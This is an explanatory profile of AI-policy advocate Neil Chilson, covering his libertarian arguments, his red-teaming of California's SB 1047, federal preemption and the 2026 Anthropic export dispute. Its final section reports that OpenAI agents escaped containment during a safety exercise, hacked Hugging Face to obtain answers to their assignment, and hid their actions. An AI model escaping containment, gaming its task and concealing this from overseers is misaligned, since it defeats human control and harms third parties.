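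It is difficult to get from the description to the advice. Sandefur, a libertarian lawyer, had already argued against the economist Friedrich Hayek that spontaneous order, Hayek's name for much the same thing, doesn't tell legislators what they ought to do. As Cato Unbound presents his argument, whether an order is imposed or spontaneous depends on the observer's point of view. A new law looks like an imposed design to the people drafting it, but to someone looking at the whole society it is one experiment among many, and so part of the spontaneous order.

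Nobody directs the thousands of cars in a city, and their movement is a good example of emergent order. It also depends on a rule, set in advance for everyone, about which side of the road to drive on. The book's principles are a useful warning against overconfidence, but a legislator can't use them to identify which rules emergent order depends on.

Chilson promoted the book mostly through podcasts and essays, and it has drawn more friendly conversation than close criticism. In a later podcast, Community Networks' *More Than the Sum of the Parts*, he discussed the book with Christopher Mitchell, who campaigns for locally owned broadband networks. They talked about how people in technology policy can reach very different answers to the same questions.

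### Utah State and the turn to AI

By 2023 Chilson had moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) at Utah State University. His job was to study how different kinds of regulation help or hold back innovation, focusing on competition policy and new technologies such as AI. Like his previous work, the center had Koch backing. In 2017 the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman family's foundation each pledged $25 million to the university's business school, partly to create the center.

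He had begun writing about AI before he arrived. The biography that the Senate Rules Committee published lists a 2022 paper, "The Coming Onslaught of 'Algorithmic Fairness' Regulations", for the Regulatory Transparency Project, a Federalist Society program. In March 2023, many prominent people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, he argued in USA Today that pausing AI development would be a mistake. He also sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, after it asked how audits and similar checks could make AI systems more accountable.

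In August 2023, Chilson objected to the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in a National Review article titled "The Feds' ChatGPT Probe Threatens Free Speech". He had held up the agency's case-by-case enforcement as the better model, but he evidently did not support it in every case, least of all when it involved speech.

On 27 September 2023 he testified to the Senate Rules Committee at a hearing on AI and elections. The senators were considering whether to restrict or label AI-generated material in political ads, which related to both his work on speech and his newer work on AI.

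A speaker biography from Stand Together also credits him as the first person known to have sent a federal agency AI-written comments in the name of AI bots. The biography does not name the agency or the date, and the claim probably comes from Chilson himself. He was not the first to send an agency AI-written comments. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to produce about a thousand comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal and submitted them to the federal government. Weiss meant his comments to pass as the work of ordinary citizens, though, while Chilson says he filed his for the bots, so the biography's claim could be true only in that much narrower and more playful sense.

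## What does he do, and argue, as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute?

Chilson joined the Abundance Institute in 2024, its first year. Several of his colleagues there had also come from the CGO, including the chief executive, Christopher Koopman, who had run it. Chilson was writing for the institute by March, when he sent the National Telecommunications and Information Administration a comment on AI models that anyone can download and run. One listing from that year gives his title as senior adviser, but his biography for the Freedom and Progress 2024 conference gives it as head of AI policy. He still had that title in June 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*.

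### Briefing legislators

Chilson told Lloyd in 2025 that much of his work is talking to state and federal legislators about what AI can do, what risks they have heard about, and whether they need a new law. State legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills since that January. He thought some of them addressed real gaps in the law, but that many dealt with problems existing law already covered. For example, using an AI-cloned voice to trick a grandmother out of her savings is already fraud.

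State legislators are hard to reach. Many work part-time, have other jobs and employ few staff, and some legislatures meet only every other year. The institute therefore often starts with a think tank in the state, whose staff may know little about technology but know whom to call. Chilson advises people meeting with legislators to "be there, be brief, and be gone."

Chilson also runs legislative red teaming exercises, a smaller part of the job that he especially enjoys. In computer security, a red team attacks its own side's system to find the weak points before an enemy does. Chilson brings together academics, technologists and students to do the same to a bill. Each takes a role, such as a state attorney general, the head of an AI laboratory or the leader of a civil rights group, and writes down the most selfish version of that person's motives. Then they look for ways to twist the bill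 to serve those motives. He thinks engineers learn the most from the exercise, because they tend to expect a law to run as written, like code.

### Red teaming a California bill

He announced the program in his newsletter, Out of Control, in the summer of 2024, and included a worked example. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* examined SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), no other state effort on AI had caused as much controversy. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, to take reasonable care to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", and to file statements that they had complied. Chilson argued that the bill demanded processes, and promises about those processes, because nobody knew which technical practices would prevent such harm.

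His first scenario is set in 2030. A security company called MobHit sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting, as a CrowdStrike update did worldwide in July 2024. MobHit had tested the update with a small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on Clod, a model made by Anthropomorphic. The outage causes $400 million in damage, and one woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails.

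The player is an ambitious prosecutor. MobHit did not build the model and the subcontractor has little money, so the prosecutor goes after Anthropomorphic and first searches its safety filings for mistakes. If there are none, the prosecutor turns to the bill's broader language. The $400 million in damage is below a $500 million threshold, but it is close, and the bill also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". The prosecutor then cites the disaster itself as evidence that the company did not take reasonable care.

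In the second scenario, nothing has gone wrong, but the official in charge wants to stop AI development. The bill required developers to send the state a copy of their protocols. The official opens an investigation as soon as a copy arrives, demands more information, and asks a court to halt the project in the meantime. The official might also issue guidance saying that reasonable safeguards rule out releasing any model for public download.

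Chilson based both scenarios on what he had seen at the FTC. He thought SB 1047 resembled an FTC consent order like Uber's. Such orders typically bind a company for twenty years and, like the bill, combine a broad legal standard with required procedures, audits, record-keeping and incident reports. But a consent order follows an alleged violation, binds only the company that settled, and generally stays the same. The bill would have applied from the start to every developer above a certain size, under guidance the state could change. He called it an industry-wide consent order that presumed the industry was guilty.

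His real-world example is Facebook. A researcher violated Facebook's terms by passing data from about 50 million profiles to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Chilson says there is no evidence that this injured any user. But Facebook was already under a consent order, which gave the FTC a list of procedures to check, and the company settled for $5 billion.

A judge might well reject the $400 million argument, since a legislature that writes $500 million into a law presumably means it. Chilson replies that a judge may never see the case, because companies settle even when they think they are right. That is a good point about broad statutes, and he is well placed to make it. But his scenarios test only what could go wrong if the bill passed. A fuller exercise would also have someone play the selfish head of an AI company in a state that had voted the bill down.

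Chilson acknowledged that amendments to SB 1047 had removed criminal penalties, fees and a new regulatory office, and that the bill was "much less authoritarian than it was." He was less careful about its supporters. He called the AI safety movement's motives "deeply misguided" and guessed that most of the bill's supporters were well-off white people who did not own businesses. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the supporters' side, lists the Hollywood actors' union and Elon Musk, who owns several businesses, among the bill's backers.

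Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed a related bill by the same senator, SB 53, in 2025, as Lawfare reported.

### The case for one national rulebook

Red teaming improves one bill at a time. With a thousand bills in play, Chilson also wanted Washington to stop most of them from taking effect. In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, he and Josh Smith, the institute's energy policy lead, called for "muscular executive action" to do this in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Chilson and Smith, 2025).

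They wanted an executive order declaring that the country should have a single, light set of AI rules that regulate uses instead of models. Federal agencies would tell states which AI laws could cost them federal money, including funds for broadband and chip factories. The Justice Department would support lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate trade, even if Congress hasn't legislated on the subject.

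An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so they also proposed three kinds of federal statute. One would limit developers' liability for harm that other people cause with their models. Another would exempt developers from further state and federal requirements if they followed a short list of good practices. The third, a "right to compute", would require governments to show a compelling reason before restricting people's lawful use of computing power.

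The limit on liability is hard to reconcile with Chilson's statement to Lloyd that policy should put the cost of a harm on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For river pollution that is often the factory, and for AI it may be the business that deploys the model. A hospital that uses a general model to read scans, for example, knows far more about its patients than the model's developer does. But if a model will help anyone break into a bank, the developer can fix that once, while every bank would have to defend itself separately. By Chilson's test, the developer should bear some of the cost of those break-ins.

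Chilson and Smith made narrower proposals in the comment too, asking the White House to weigh the costs and benefits of every federal AI rule and agencies to release more of their text, images and audio for training models. They also wanted the government to change the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, to the AI Standards Institute. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many in the industry wanted a similar change, so the new name is weak evidence of Chilson's influence.

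### Two days in Congress

On 1 April 2025 he took these ideas to a House Oversight subcommittee. He asked Congress to protect developers from conflicting state rules, speed up permits for energy projects and limit lawsuits against them, and connect new power plants to the grid faster, according to the transcript, *America's AI Moonshot* (House Oversight Committee, 2025). His model was Texas, which added 25 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023, an increase he called almost double what other grids had added. In his own comment two weeks earlier, he put the runner-up at 15 gigawatts, which makes Texas's lead closer to two thirds.

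Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected to treating safeguards as obstacles. "The health, safety, and privacy of our people are not barriers," he said. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted the energy forecasts. In the early 2000s, analysts had predicted that the internet would make electricity demand surge, but demand stayed flat for two decades. He wanted data centers to shift work between sites and hours before ratepayers had to pay for new power plants.

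The next day Chilson told a House Judiciary subcommittee that AI was highly competitive. Eleven developers had built models as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and prices for access to leading models had fallen by 80 or 90 percent in a year. He warned that regulation would protect the biggest companies, because smaller ones have fewer sales over which to spread compliance costs. Alvaro Bedoya, whom President Trump had just removed as an FTC commissioner, focused on AI companies' suppliers. He described deals between cloud providers and their favored AI developers, and quoted one provider's internal admission that it could not serve a growing number of startups, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both could be right, since many companies can sell similar models at falling prices while depending on the same few suppliers of computing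 power.

He returned to the House on 30 June 2026 for the Energy and Commerce hearing. His statement covers bills on robotics, chipmaking equipment, biotechnology and open-source AI, as well as the European Union's rules for large platforms.

### Utah, Colorado and the argument over preemption

Chilson does not object to every state AI law. His favorite is Utah's, which created what the state calls a learning laboratory. A company unsure how existing rules apply to its product can negotiate an agreement with the state's Department of Commerce. The company promises certain safeguards, and in return the state gives some assurance that it won't punish the company without warning under a rule nobody knew applied.

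The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. Regulators learned from the agreement what such a company does, then proposed a bill on mental health apps in general. The legislature passed a version of the bill. Chilson wants a similar federal program.

Chilson's example of what to avoid is Colorado's law, which requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by an automated system, in decisions such as hiring. Chilson and Smith called it a law "that no one knows how to implement". Chilson thinks that AI is too vague a category for one comprehensive statute, and that fifty such statutes would be much worse than one.

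These examples also show a possible drawback of federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Utah's laboratory is the kind of small, reversible experiment that his theory of complex systems recommends, and it happened because the state was free to try it. A federal law that blocked Colorado's approach but allowed Utah's would need wording that distinguished the two, and state legislatures and lawyers would test that wording.

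In January 2026 he signed a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). It asked Congress to override "certain" state AI laws temporarily while Congress wrote a national framework. The signers argued that AI systems operate across state lines, so a few large states could set the rules for everybody, including people who can't vote there. They also argued that large companies can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules and startups can't. The signers included trade groups for technology companies and eleven state and regional think tanks.

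The main counterargument is that the states acted because Congress did not. The Carnegie Endowment describes them as filling "a perceived vacuum of congressional inaction", on privacy as well as AI. If Congress suspends their laws and then fails to agree on its own, people will have lost protections and gained nothing. According to the letter, existing laws and agencies would remain in place and the suspension would end. Both would limit the harm, but the letter did not specify how long the suspension should last or which laws it should cover, so readers can't tell how much protection people would lose in the meantime.

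Congress has been hard to persuade. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump called for a ban again that fall, but Congress still had not acted, The Independent reported. In December he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. This resembles what Chilson and Smith had proposed in March. The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the outlook again. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects the incoming members to want heavy regulation and the president to be ready to veto it. To pass, preemption will probably have to come with federal rules that Democrats can accept.

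### An "FDA for AI"

In 2026 Chilson opposed the administration whose approach he had praised. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the government was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Chilson used the FDA as his example of what goes wrong with such a system. Six years earlier, Scott Morton and Zingales had told him that by his logic the country should abolish the FDA.

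His post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* describes the FDA's delays in approving propranolol, a beta blocker. The agency approved it in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Chilson cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. People who die waiting for a drug are harder to see than people killed by one, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving too soon. But the argument also has to account for the harm the FDA prevents, as when it kept thalidomide off the American market while the drug was causing birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

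Meanwhile, the government was fighting with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. After contract talks with the Pentagon failed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the defense secretary labeled it a supply-chain risk, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a license before sharing its two newest models with any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

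Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied two days later in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. They compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. They had little sympathy for Anthropic, which they accused of whipping up panic about AI, and they suspected the order might help the company get the licensing system it wanted. But they thought every company would release new models more slowly if officials could block any model without stating their reasons. The models stayed unavailable for weeks, according to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026).

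Their remedy was a federal law on the safety of frontier models, with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilians in charge. This is more than Chilson had asked for in 2025, when he mostly wanted Washington to remove rules. It also faces the problem he had identified in SB 1047. If nobody knows which technical practices make a model safe, Congress will struggle to write clear standards and may resort to words like "reasonable". The post doesn't specify the standards.

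### Extinction

Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about how much harm AI could do. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose exactly what goals the AI systems they train end up with, that a system far more capable than people would pursue its goals at our expense, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building one. Chilson reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine Reason in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The magazine summed up the book as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress."

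He gave Lloyd a more general reason for doubt, which is that people who expect doom and people who expect utopia both wrongly imagine that the world will reach a final state and stop changing. He thinks humans will instead keep solving problems and finding new ones. This is a persuasive reply to utopians but a weak one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would say that humans can keep solving problems only if they survive the first big mistake. Case-by-case enforcement has the same limit, because it works only if people survive one case to deal with the next.

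Some of the people who build these systems share the fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people in the field believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed with the warning and put his own estimate above 10 percent, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Such estimates are judgments, not measurements, but they show what is at stake in the argument about delay. Chilson estimated that SB 1047 would hold up the largest models by three to six months. That delay would be worthwhile if Hubinger is right and it made the models even slightly safer, but it would achieve nothing if Chilson is right.

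In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress may take to pass a law. He now thinks the transparency laws his company supported are inadequate. Chilson's approach of waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives early enough to use.

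In 2024 Chilson wrote that the threat was "deeply hypothetical" and that there was "exactly zero evidence" of a special risk from the largest models that ordinary liability and consumer protection law could not handle. Some evidence has since emerged. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Senator Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, which would enact roughly what Chilson had objected to in the book.

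The attack makes "hypothetical" hard to defend but only partly undermines the rest of his claim. Hacking is already illegal, and a hacked company can sue whoever was responsible. Existing law is enough only if the damage is small enough to repair afterward.
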